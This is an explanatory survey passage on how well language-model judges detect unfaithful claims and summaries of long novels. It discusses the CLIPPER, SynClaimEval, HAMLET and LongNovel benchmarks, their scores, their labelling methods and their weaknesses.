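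One true claim about *The Picture of Dorian Gray* is that Dorian confesses his love for Sibyl Vane, then cruelly rejects her because she performs poorly as Juliet. In the false version, she performs excellently and they marry. The explanation for the true claim cites chapters 4, 7 and 8.

This false claim changes two details, though the instruction was to change one. Another pair about the same novel changes three: Lord Henry criticises Basil's portrait instead of praising it, he suggests destroying it instead of exhibiting it, and Basil refuses because of its monetary value instead of for personal reasons. Each extra change gives a checker another chance to notice an error, so some of CLIPPER's false claims are probably easier to catch than those NoCha's readers wrote by hand.

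### Why not write the claims from the book itself?

Pham and colleagues also tried writing claims straight from the text, but only 26.9% of these were free of errors, compared with 83.3% of those written from outlines. Of the claims from the raw text, 29% were misattributed, presumably to the wrong chapters, and 17% were duplicates. A wrong chapter reference does harm because it appears in the explanation, which is part of what the small model learns to imitate.

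The people who checked the claims knew the six novels, which included *Frankenstein* and *Alice in Wonderland*. This matters because the automatic filter compares claims with the outline and so can't detect mistakes in the outline. The 83.3% appears to be 55 of 66 claims, which is a small sample, but a gap of 56 percentage points is much too wide to be chance.

Outlines are also cheaper. A claim that spans several chapters costs about 7 cents to write from outlines and 9 cents from the raw book. If the overall error rates apply to such claims, an error-free one costs about 8 cents from outlines and 33 cents from the book. Pham and colleagues estimate that a human-written claim in NoCha cost about $1.70.

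### Large gains on one test and smaller gains on another

The next step was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Each example contained the full book and a claim, followed by the explanation and verdict the model should produce. The trained model therefore checks a claim against the full book, without the outline.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on NoCha and on 1,000 new pairs of CLIPPER claims about 53 books. The scores are pair accuracies, so guessing gives 25%.

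| Model | CLIPPER test, before | CLIPPER test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| ProLong-8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

In early 2025, the NoCha scores were the highest yet for models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but they were less than half of o1-preview's 67.4%. A model with a pair accuracy of 32.2% can judge at most 66% of single claims correctly. After training, the three models scored within 0.2 points of one another on NoCha, although they had been almost eight points apart before. This suggests that the training claims, or the small size of all three models, limited their scores.

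Pham and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to details that outlines leave out. A seven-sentence outline can cover the main events of a chapter but not the length of an engagement that a character mentions once, and NoCha's readers looked for such details. The prompts for writing claims also forbid interpretation, which makes the labels more dependable but excludes many claims about states, such as whether a ghost who plays music for the heroine is benevolent. A model trained on CLIPPER therefore sees few claims of either kind, and a test built from the same kind of outline doesn't reveal the weakness.

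The models might also have scored highly because the false claims were worded in a recognizable way. The researchers tested this by giving the models the claims without the books. The trained models scored between 14% and 25%, no better than guessing. This rules out obvious cues in the wording, but pair accuracy can miss subtler ones, because a model that calls every claim false scores zero however the claims are worded. Training a model on the claims alone would have been a stricter test.

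### Short stories and single chapters

Pham and colleagues trained another copy of ProLong on claims about short stories, and it scored 63.0% on the CLIPPER test and 24.1% on NoCha. Compared with the scores in the table, that is about 70% of the gain from training on whole novels on the CLIPPER test and about half on NoCha. The comparison is rough because the trained copies started from a more basic version of ProLong than the one in the "before" columns. But much of what the models learned seems to have been how to break down a claim and reach a verdict, which models can learn from short stories.

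Training on claims about single chapters also worked better than training on claims that span the book. ProLong scored 79.2% after training on 8,000 single-chapter claims and 75.0% after training on book-level ones. The chapter-trained model scored higher even on the book-level half of the test, at 78.2% against 74.8%.

Pham and colleagues think that models of this size can't manage the reasoning that book-level claims need. A model that can't connect chapter 4 with chapter 7 may learn to copy the form of an explanation that does, without learning to find the evidence. With a single chapter, it can at least practise finding a passage and comparing it with the claim. This is plausible, but a higher rate of wrong labels among the book-level claims would produce the same result, and the hand-checked sample is too small to rule that out. The lead on the book-level half is also only 17 pairs out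 of 500. Larger models might benefit more from the harder claims, but Pham and colleagues lacked the computing budget to train any above 70 billion parameters.

### False claims that still got through

After training, Qwen wrongly rejected 37 true book-level claims and accepted 97 false ones. The paper describes the sample both as 1,000 pairs and as 1,000 claims, but only 1,000 claims, or 500 pairs, fits the model's overall score. On that basis, Qwen rejected 7% of true claims and accepted 19% of false ones. In 95 pairs, it accepted both the true claim and the false one.

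The researchers sorted those 95 pairs by the detail that made the claim false. Some fell into more than one category.

| Changed detail | Share of the 95 missed claims |
|---|---|
| Event | 43.2% |
| Person | 31.6% |
| Object | 15.8% |
| Location | 13.7% |
| Time | 6.3% |
| Feeling or attitude | 4.2% |

In one example, masked rustlers steal a herd of cattle that later turns up in General Pasquale's possession. The false version replaces Pasquale with a man called Harrison. In another, a space crew explores a planet by jet boat without landing, and the false version has them land their ship. Events head the list, but the table counts only the misses, so it doesn't show that events are the hardest to check. If most of the false claims in the test involve a changed event, most of the misses will too.

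Accuracy was highest when the events in a claim were 40,000 to 60,000 tokens apart in the book, and about 10% lower when they were closer together or further apart. One passage can be enough to refute a false claim that mentions events from several chapters, which may explain why accuracy did not fall steadily with distance. For example, if the only wrong detail is who had the cattle, the passage where they turn up is enough. CLIPPER's "book-level" label describes where the events come from, and the evidence scope of the false claim can be much narrower.

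The trained models' explanations improved more than their verdicts on NoCha. The share of explanations that mentioned only events found in the outline of the chapter they cited rose from between 12% and 20% before training to between 67% and 81% afterwards. Some of this gain reflects a change of format, because untrained Llama often gave a generic answer without citing a chapter, which can't pass the test. The score also counts a true detail as an error if the outline omits it. Even so, a chapter number makes a verdict much quicker for an editor to check.

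### The same recipe on reports and meetings

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) applied the compress-first method to government reports, medical papers, council meetings and stories, with more modest results. GPT-4o summarised each document in at most 1,000 words and wrote claims from the summary. Three annotators agreed with the labels on at least 97% of a sample of 540 claims, so the labels seem to be accurate.

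The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 of the claims. On a separate test about long financial reports, Llama's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.63 after training on a mixture of claim types. Training it on about 17,000 short examples written by people gave 0.61, and combining the two datasets gave 0.65. Qwen's F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62. The method seems to bring a weak checker closer to a stronger one, though training on short texts gives much of the same improvement.

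On Elaraby and Maheswari's own test, training Llama on claims that link several facts helped at least as much as training it on simpler ones. This looks like the opposite of CLIPPER's result with single chapters, but the researchers had cut the training documents to at most 16,000 tokens before summarising them, so even the linked claims required far less searching than a claim about a whole novel.

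### Checking a claim against the outline

An outline could also replace the book as evidence. The judge would read about a tenth as much text, but it could not check details that the outline leaves out, just as a judge that relies on search cannot check details the search fails to find.

An outline can also be wrong. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) gives examples from a 40-chapter novel that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using a running summary. Chapter 13 gives Vale's birth year as 1961, but the summary puts it at "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 repeats that year. Another character's birthday moves from 14 March to 17 October. A judge checking claims about the early chapters against that summary would reject the right dates and accept the wrong ones. CLIPPER's outlines should drift less because the model writes each one directly from its chapter rather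 than repeatedly revising an earlier summary.

Structured records may preserve states better than prose. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a memory for fiction writers that stores each fact with its evidence and the range of chapters in which it holds. If Marta and Tomas are estranged from chapter 5 until they reconcile in chapter 30, the record shows when the estrangement ends, and a checker could use it to reject "Marta never forgave Tomas". This works only if the model that builds the record classifies Marta's arrival with a suitcase as a reconciliation.

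Jeong and colleagues tested this extraction step on stories with human-labelled relationships between characters. The lists from their repeated extraction scored 95.7 for similarity to the human lists, compared with 86.3 for a single pass. The score measures how close two texts are in meaning, so a list that calls a cousin a brother might score almost as high as a correct one.

### HAMLET's tree of facts

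Outlines have a different role in HAMLET, a test for summarisers that Lee, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. They cut 16 novels, averaging 101,000 tokens and mostly published in January 2025, into 407 excerpts of about 4,000 tokens. For each excerpt, GPT-4o wrote two trees of key facts, one about the plot and one about themes and character.

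A tree has three levels: root, branches and leaves. In one novel, a writer named Alix is working on the memoir of a man called Sebastian. The root, or main point, of one excerpt is that a secret about Tyler makes her feel conflicted about the job. A branch adds that she knows the secret and is unsure whether it can stay hidden. The leaves give details, such as that River and Julie also know the secret and that River is loyal to Tyler.

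GPT-4o then removed facts it judged unsupported, subjective or trivial, including about 30% of the leaves and 4% of the roots. Three graduate students agreed with about 96% of its decisions in a sample of 1,185 facts. They reviewed decisions GPT-4o had already made, which tends to raise agreement.

GPT-4o wrote a question from each tree. The model under test received the whole novel and answered the question with a short summary. GPT-4o then checked which key facts the summary contained and whether each sentence was faithful. The six main models included 76% to 95% of the roots, depending on the model and the part of the book, but only 11% to 38% of the leaves. The summaries therefore left out most small details, even when the question pointed to the right part of the story.

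### Ninety per cent agreement, but on what?

Lee and colleagues report that their automatic scoring agrees with experts more than 90% of the time. This includes 98.1% agreement on whether a summary contains a given key fact, which can be judged without the book. Agreement on faithfulness was 91.6%, based on a sample of 600 judgements by the same three students.

| Checker | Text supplied | Agreement with experts on faithfulness |
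|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with an earlier method called FineSurE | Whole novel | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | Excerpt | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Excerpt | 64.3% |
| Majority of three crowd workers | Excerpt | 67.8% |

The study calls its measure "binary accuracy" but shortens it to bACC, the usual abbreviation for balanced accuracy. The ambiguity matters little here. The judge found about 56% of the models' sentences faithful, so a checker with no skill would score around 50% on either measure. GPT-4o scored barely higher than that when given the whole novel. Using the excerpt also cut the cost of checking from $10.50 to $0.53.

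HAMLET also finds that judges do poorly when they read whole books. It gets its high score by directing the judge to the ten pages from which the question was written. A person checking an ordinary summary does not know which pages to read, and retrieval often failed to find the right ones in FABLES and NoCha.

The shorter text can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o got only 65% of NoCha's pairs right when it had just the relevant story, which means it got at most 83% of single claims right. HAMLET's errors seem easier to spot. In the preprint of the same paper (which lists the first two authors in the other order), Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that 95% of the errors involved information the judge could not find in the text, and only 5% misstated something that was there.

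In the judge's instructions, "the text" means the excerpt. A model given the whole novel may answer a question by accurately describing something that happens 100 pages later, and the judge will mark that sentence unfaithful. It is much easier to notice that a sentence belongs to a different scene than that it says the wrong man has the cattle.

This would help explain why HAMLET's judge rejected about 44% of sentences, while FABLES' readers found 8% of claims unfaithful and another 13% partly supported. HAMLET's questions require more detail than a general book summary, so its models may also have made more real mistakes. Checking the rejected sentences against the rest of each novel would separate the two causes, but HAMLET reports no such check.

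The same problem affects the 52.9% figure. Lee and colleagues write that the experts decided whether the "source document" supported each sentence, which could mean the novel or the excerpt. If it meant the excerpt, the judge with the whole novel lost points whenever it correctly accepted a sentence supported only by another chapter. The 39-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o therefore probably overstates how much length hurts performance. NoCha's comparison of single stories with whole collections is better evidence because its claims had the same correct labels in both conditions.

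The 91.6% is also weak evidence that a judge can detect contradictions. If the 600 sentences were typical, about 264 were unfaithful and only 13 or so misstated the excerpt. A judge could miss all 13 and score only two or three points lower. GPT-4o itself sorted the errors into types, so any misstatement it overlooked is not counted in the 5%.

The score also would not carry over to summaries with fewer errors. In FABLES, where 8% of claims are unfaithful, about half of such a judge's flags would be false alarms.

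State claims are a particular problem for a judge that sees only an excerpt. In the passage, Alix first reasons that River must be loyal to Tyler, since he has kept the secret for years. A few lines later, she wonders whether River and Julie have set her up and want the secret to come out. The tree records River's loyalty as a fact. If a later chapter confirmed her suspicion, a summary that called River disloyal would be faithful to the novel, but HAMLET's judge would probably reject it.

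## Detection as the text grows from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens: LongNovel

HAMLET's judge did far better with ten pages than with a whole novel, but the correct labels may have changed along with the text, which makes the gap hard to interpret. *LongNovel* (August 2026), a benchmark from East China Normal University, the video company iQIYI and elsewhere, tests judges on summaries of texts at four lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its researchers conclude that detection gets worse as the text grows. Several judges did get worse, but the best one did slightly better on the longest texts than on the shortest.

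### From chapters to long texts

About half of the texts are Chinese and the rest are English. The Chinese texts come from 29 books, ten of which supply the test set. Sixteen people who had specialised in Chinese language and literature summarised these books in sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One person drafted each summary and two others revised it. The English texts are chapters from BookSum, an earlier collection that pairs novels with human-written chapter summaries.

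A program joined neighbouring sections until the text reached the target length, and joined their summaries in the same order. Gemini 3 Pro then shortened each joined summary to 900 words for the shortest texts and 1,500 for the longest. The content of the faithful summaries in the test therefore comes from people, but most of the wording is Gemini's.

The researchers counted tokens with the Qwen3 tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the same text into smaller pieces, so the "100,000-token" texts average about 140,000 GPT-4o tokens.

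The published English examples come from *Sense and Sensibility* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, which most of the tested models have almost certainly seen in training. In one unfaithful summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, Elinor falls for Robert Ferrars instead of his brother Edward. A judge that learned the plot in training can reject this summary without finding the passage, so the English half of the test may partly measure prior knowledge of the novels.

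### Natural errors and planted errors

The unfaithful summaries come from two processes. In one, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o summarised the texts, and any mistakes arose naturally. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the summaries from 0 to 5 for consistency and gave reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash read both assessments and made the final decision. A score of 0 to 2 counts as unfaithful and 3 to 5 as faithful.

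In the other process, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted errors in the human-written summaries, changing as little as one sentence. The researchers wrote separate instructions for eight types of error:

- a wrong person, place or organisation
- a wrong number
- a wrong relationship, such as a father in place of a teacher
- a statement turned into its opposite
- a changed action or outcome
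- events in the wrong order
- a false cause
- an invented event or feeling

According to its instructions, the model that planted the errors worked from the summary and a list of names and numbers, without the novel, so an error could contradict the summary without contradicting the book. For example, if the summary says a man agreed at once and the model changes this to "after some hesitation", the book may well describe hesitation that the summary left out.

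The published totals show how many summaries of each kind the test contains.

| Text length | Faithful: shortened human summaries | Faithful: model summaries | Unfaithful: model summaries | Unfaithful: planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 64 | 36 | 52 | 48 |
| 32,000 tokens | 69 | 31 | 39 | 61 |
| 64,000 tokens | 41 | 9 | 23 | 27 |
| 100,000 tokens | 38 | 12 | 30 | 20 |

Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 test summaries and settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement on whether a summary was unfaithful was 0.902. However, they saw each unfaithful summary next to a faithful counterpart. When the two differ in a single sentence, a reader can compare them to find it and check only that sentence against the novel. The judges saw one summary at a time, so they couldn't do this. The high agreement is therefore evidence that the checked labels are sound, but it doesn't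 show how well people would find the errors without that comparison.

### Scores at four lengths

Each judge read the entire text and one summary, then gave a score from 0 to 5 with reasons. The table shows balanced accuracy at each length, followed by the two rates it averages, for the shortest and longest lengths only.

| Judge | 16k | 32k | 64k | 100k | Unfaithful caught, 16k and 100k | Faithful not passed, 16k and 100k |
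|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 73%, 82% | 16%, 16% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% | 77%, 78% | 20%, 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75%, 68% | 24%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 59%, 38% | 4%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58%, 36% | 7%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% | 20%, 32% | 2%, 16% |
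| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 16%, 18% | 3%, 22% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% | 2%, 0% | 2%, 38% |

The researchers counted a missing or unusable verdict as wrong, so a judge can score well below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% at both 64,000 and 100,000 tokens because it never returned a usable score. MiniCheck-7B's 31% probably has a similar cause. At 100,000 tokens it caught none of the unfaithful summaries but failed to pass 38% of the faithful ones, as one would expect if it often gave no answer and passed the summary whenever it did answer.

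In the re-test of FABLES, a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had caught 60% of the unfaithful claims, judging single claims against chunks of 32,000 tokens. In LongNovel, it received a whole summary and a whole text. For a small entailment model, this difference in set-up evidently matters much more than the length of the book.

### A decline in some judges

Between the shortest and longest texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell 8.5 points and GPT-5.2-chat's fell 4.5, while DeepSeek-v4-flash's rose 4.5. Nearly all of Claude's drop came between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and its score was flat after that. Qwen3-32B's score hardly changed, but it was already low on the shortest texts.

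All three changes are too small to be clearly different from zero in a test of this size. The two longest lengths have only 100 summaries each, and the published 95% intervals at 100,000 tokens run from 58% to 76% for Claude, 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2-chat and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. The margin of error for the change between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, calculated from the published rates, is about 11 points for Claude, 10 for GPT-5.2-chat and 9 for DeepSeek-v4-flash.

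The true margins are probably wider still, because neighbouring items overlap. Each stretch of text starts about halfway through the previous one, so a judge that misreads a shared chapter may get several summaries wrong.

The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-v3 and DeepSeek-r1. The share of unfaithful summaries each caught fell by more than 20 percentage points between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Both were already lenient at 16,000 tokens and became more so. In NoCha, adding irrelevant stories also strengthened a judge's existing bias toward one answer. GPT-5.2-chat caught as many unfaithful summaries at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000 but rejected more faithful ones.

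Even where the decline is real, text length may not be its only cause. The longer texts have longer summaries, with more statements to check. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges' accuracy did not simply fall as the writing they assessed got longer, and that the pattern varied across datasets. The summaries also become more condensed, from one word for about 18 tokens of text at 16,000 tokens to one for about 67 at 100,000, so each sentence has to generalise over much more of the story. The share of planted errors among the unfaithful summaries also changes as the texts get longer, from 48% to 61%, 54% and then 40%.

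A cleaner test keeps the task fixed and changes only the amount of text, as NoCha did when it compared single stories with whole collections. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) ran such a test in mathematics, question answering and coding. Five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance as the input grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance dropped similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question. Longer input can therefore reduce performance in ways that better retrieval wouldn't fix, at least in the models of 2025. But DeepSeek-v4-flash's scores suggest that this drop doesn't necessarily occur in this task at 100,000 tokens.

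### Where the summary stands, and reasoning first

Claude's score depended more on the prompt's layout than on the novel's length. The figures above come from prompts with the summary after the novel. With the summary first, Claude's balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% to 59.0% at 16,000 tokens and from 67.0% to 48.0% at 100,000. GPT-5.2-chat's score did not change at 16,000 tokens and fell by three points at 100,000, so the gap between the two judges was much wider when the summary came first.

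Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict helped Claude at three of the four lengths. At 100,000 tokens, its score rose from 67.0% to 75.0%, and it caught 80% of the unfaithful summaries instead of 68%. With this prompt, Claude's score was only three points lower on the longest texts than on the shortest.

The same request made DeepSeek-v3 worse at every length, by two to six points, and also lowered DeepSeek-r1's scores. DeepSeek-v3 became more lenient, as GPT-4 did in StorySumm when it reasoned first. GPT-5.2-chat barely changed. The effect varied by model, so it makes sense to try both prompts on a sample with known answers before using a judge on long texts.

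### Retrieval with more than half the book

The researchers also tested retrieval on the two longest sets, using a different method from the searches in FABLES and NoCha, which picked out a few short passages.

1. A program cuts the novel into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, without splitting sentences.
2. It matches each piece of the summary to a similar block of the novel. The matches may only move forward through the book, on the assumption that a summary follows the order of the story.
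3. The judge reads the matching block with a wide stretch of text on either side.
4. If the judge rejects the piece, it reads the piece again with the whole novel. A second rejection makes the summary unfaithful.

For the 100,000-token texts, the wide stretches total about 59,000 tokens per call, so the judge still reads more than half of the book for each piece. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a search that returns only five passages would work.

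With this method, DeepSeek-v3 scored 51.0% at 64,000 tokens and 50.0% at 100,000, no better than guessing. It had passed 98% of the faithful summaries when it judged them whole, but only 16% and 8% with the pieces. Wrong rejections add up over dozens of pieces, which is consistent with DeepSeek-v3 doing better when the pieces were larger.

GPT-5.2-chat made fewer such mistakes. Its score rose from 81.0% to 83.0% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.0% to 75.0% at 100,000, gains too small to distinguish from no improvement. The method uses fewer tokens than checking every piece against the entire novel, but it needs many calls instead of the one needed to judge the whole summary.

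The retrieval judge's instructions would also cause errors on state claims. The judge must accept a description that matches an early part of the story even if later events overturn it, so it would accept "Marta never forgave Tomas" despite the later reconciliation.

### Three judges and one majority

The majority verdict of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0%, 81.5%, 83.0% and 82.0% at the four lengths, from shortest to longest. This was 3.5 points above DeepSeek-v4-flash alone on the shortest texts, level with it at 64,000 tokens and one point below it at 100,000. A panel of Claude and the two older DeepSeek models scored 68.0% at each of the two longest lengths.

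A majority vote corrects one judge's mistake only when the other two judges get the same item right. If the first panel's errors had been independent, it would have scored about 87% at 16,000 tokens and 84% at 100,000. Shared errors therefore explain much of the disappointing result on short texts. On the longest texts, voting would have added little even if the errors had been independent, because two fairly weak judges can outvote a better one.

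Other studies have measured how far judges share their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families short entailment tasks, each with labels from 100 people. The method treats each judge's answers as a series of hits and misses and computes the average correlation between judges. The number of independent votes that carry the same information is

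effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The best single judge matched or beat the panel in all three collections, once by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

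Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. On one collection, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five smaller open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the equivalent number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

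None of these three tasks involved a novel, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also missed mostly the same unfaithful claims in FABLES. Unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence that a summary is faithful than approval from three independent readings would be.

### How the judges went wrong

Some mistakes came from attaching a true detail to the wrong person or event. In one Chinese historical novel, the emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion, while another 70,000 have gone to a different war. In the summary, he sends 70,000 against the rebels. A DeepSeek-v4 judge gave it full marks on a 16,000-token text. The number 70,000 appears in the novel near a discussion of the fighting, so a judge that looks for it without checking which army it describes will accept the claim.

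Qwen3-32B made the same kind of error about a state. In a fantasy novel, Chen Ying explains that she can see an object's past by touching it. The summary gives this talent to Gao Yang, the man she is talking to, but the judge found that this claim matched the text perfectly.

The opposite mistake is to reject a sound paraphrase. In a tale of court intrigue, an adviser tells an ambitious official that he has made his move and that they need only wait quietly. The summary says that the adviser told the official to wait quietly for the right moment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled this an altered event, on the reading that the adviser meant he had already begun to act. It also flagged a false causal link where the summary only mentions two things in succession, and classed a slightly awkward phrase about an eldest brother as a wrong number.

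InternLM2.5-20B rejected a faithful statement that two children had run away from an orphanage. Its reason was that they were another boy's friends and not children from the orphanage, although they could be both. GLM-4-9B offered a correction to a scene from *Tess*, but its replacement for the words about Tess striking Alec with her glove was identical to the original.

Some false alarms are less clearly mistakes, because LongNovel's standard of faithfulness is lenient. A summary with generalised details, a changed tone or simplified causes still gets a 3 and counts as faithful. The guidelines for the human checkers also allow reasonable inferences. In one of their examples, a general's army is snowed in and will be at full strength by spring, so a summary may say that he is expected to march south in spring. A strict reader, like those who labelled the re-test of FABLES, might ask for more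 evidence. The judges received the scoring scale but not these worked examples, and some of their false alarms may come from applying a stricter standard than the human checkers did.

In other failures, the judge found errors but still gave the wrong verdict. Qwen3-8B detected that a summary mixed up the Ferrars brothers, with the wrong one marrying Lucy Steele. It listed four types of error, then gave the summary a 3, which counts as faithful. A program could detect many such contradictions by comparing the score with the list of errors.

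On very long texts, some models failed to do the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered one 100,000-token prompt with a long synopsis of a crime novel, with headings and a section on themes, but gave no verdict on the summary it had received. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a sentence about the plot. GLM-4-9B repeated one supposed correction until its answer reached its length limit. The benchmark counts these as errors, which is fair if the judge runs unattended. But an editor would notice a missing verdict and could ask again, and would get no such warning of a confident wrong verdict.

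The researchers also compared the judges' reasons with the known errors to see which types each judge had found. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. False causes were also hard for all the judges. A number often appears in a single sentence, while the order of two events may depend on passages that are far apart, and each event is true on its own.

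### Training on planted errors

Fine-tuning produced the largest gains in the study. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,354 examples with texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Its balanced accuracy rose from 56.8% to 77.3% at 16,000 tokens and from 48.0% to 76.0% at 100,000, a length not in the training data. At 100,000 tokens, it accepted 98% of the faithful summaries and caught 54% of the unfaithful ones, up from 18%. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 72.0%. Llama 3.1 8B improved on short texts but still failed to answer most of the time on long ones.

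A trained eight-billion-parameter model scored about as well as GPT-5.2-chat, at a much lower running cost. It is unclear how well this result would hold for other summaries, because the same models planted the errors in both the training and test sets using the same eight instructions, although the books differed.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a comparison of tests for unfaithful output, warn that scores on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to mistakes models make on their own. One reason is that a planted error can leave traces in the wording. A detector in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) was trained on a dataset in which a language model had been told to write the wrong answers. When the researchers removed the source, the detector's F1 fell by only about 1% on questions with short answers, but from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries,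 so it did need the source to judge summaries.

A judge could also beat chance on LongNovel's test by recognising the style of the model that wrote each summary. At 100,000 tokens, most of the faithful summaries are in Gemini's words, and 30 of the 42 by GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o are unfaithful. Flagging everything by those three models would give a balanced accuracy of 68% without reading the novels, slightly above Claude's score. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B can't have followed this rule, because it accepted 49 of the 50 faithful summaries, including at least 11 of the 12 by those models. It may have used subtler clues, and a run without the novels, like the one Pham and colleagues did for CLIPPER, would help to show whether it did.

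The researchers trained a version of each model on the model-written summaries alone. Adding the human summaries and their altered copies raised Qwen3-8B's score by 19 to 20 points at the three shorter lengths but by only five at 100,000 tokens, where planted errors are least common. Qwen3-32B shows a similar pattern. The researchers take the gains as proof that planted errors make good training material. They may be right, but the added material nearly tripled the number of training examples and closely resembles much of the test.

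Separate scores for natural and planted errors would be more informative. Of the 100 unfaithful summaries at 32,000 tokens, 61 contained planted errors and 39 contained natural ones. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B caught 63 of the 100, which could include all 39 summaries with natural errors or as few as two.

Some evidence suggests that such training can transfer. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements that Qwen3-32B had planted in reviews of scientific papers. The detectors' F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when other models had planted the errors. In 1,161 real reviews, annotators found 20 genuine errors, and a trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20. It also flagged 22.1% of the rest, or about 250, so only around 7% of its flags were correct. The recall is encouraging, but reviews are far shorter than novels.

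### Labels from models related to the judges

Several of the models used to build the benchmark were also tested on it or are closely related to models that were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted errors and then served as a judge. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-9B judged a set that included their own summaries. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped set the labels used to score GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Language-model judges can favour text written by models in the same family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of 5,364 answers with human ratings of the same answers. Because a judge's own answers may really be better, the study estimated how much higher the judge rated them than other models' answers that people had rated as equal in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured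 answers from other models in their families. The effects were small, and for most models they were weaker on summaries than on open-ended questions.

In LongNovel, such favouritism could lower or raise a judge's score. A judge that is lenient towards a related model's writing will miss more of its errors and score lower. But if a judge makes the same mistakes as the models that set the labels, it will score higher, because the labels contain those mistakes too. DeepSeek-v4-flash was unrelated to the models that wrote, altered or labelled the summaries, yet it had the highest score of any single judge at the three longer lengths. Relatedness between models therefore doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, though it may have shifted scores by a few points.

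The labellers' limited ability is probably a bigger problem than their relation to the models being tested. To label a model's summary of a 100,000-token text, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had to do the same task on which the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%. If the labellers had the human-written summaries, these would have helped, but they leave out most of the novel's details. The two researchers who checked 204 summaries corrected some wrong labels, and others probably remain among the summaries they didn't check.

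If labels become less reliable as the text grows, scores will fall even if the judges are no worse. Suppose that all the labels are right at 16,000 tokens and that a random 10% are wrong at 100,000. A judge that scored 75.5% on the short texts, as Claude did, would then score about 70% on the long ones without making any more mistakes. That drop is more than half of the decline in Claude's score.

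## Contradictions inside a long story: plot holes and consistency errors

Someone checking a summary against a novel knows which claims to look up. If the summary says that Elinor falls for Robert Ferrars, the checker can turn to the scenes with Elinor and the Ferrars brothers. An editor checking whether a novel contradicts itself has no such starting point, because any sentence could be the mistake, and the sentence it conflicts with could be hundreds of pages away.

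### Finding the two passages

A text with n sentences contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences. A 40-sentence story has 780 pairs, and a novel of 8,000 sentences has about 32 million. Comparing them all is slow and produces false alarms. Suppose a model wrongly flags one in every 300 consistent pairs as a contradiction, and its errors are independent. It will flag about 93% of 40-sentence stories that contain no contradiction.

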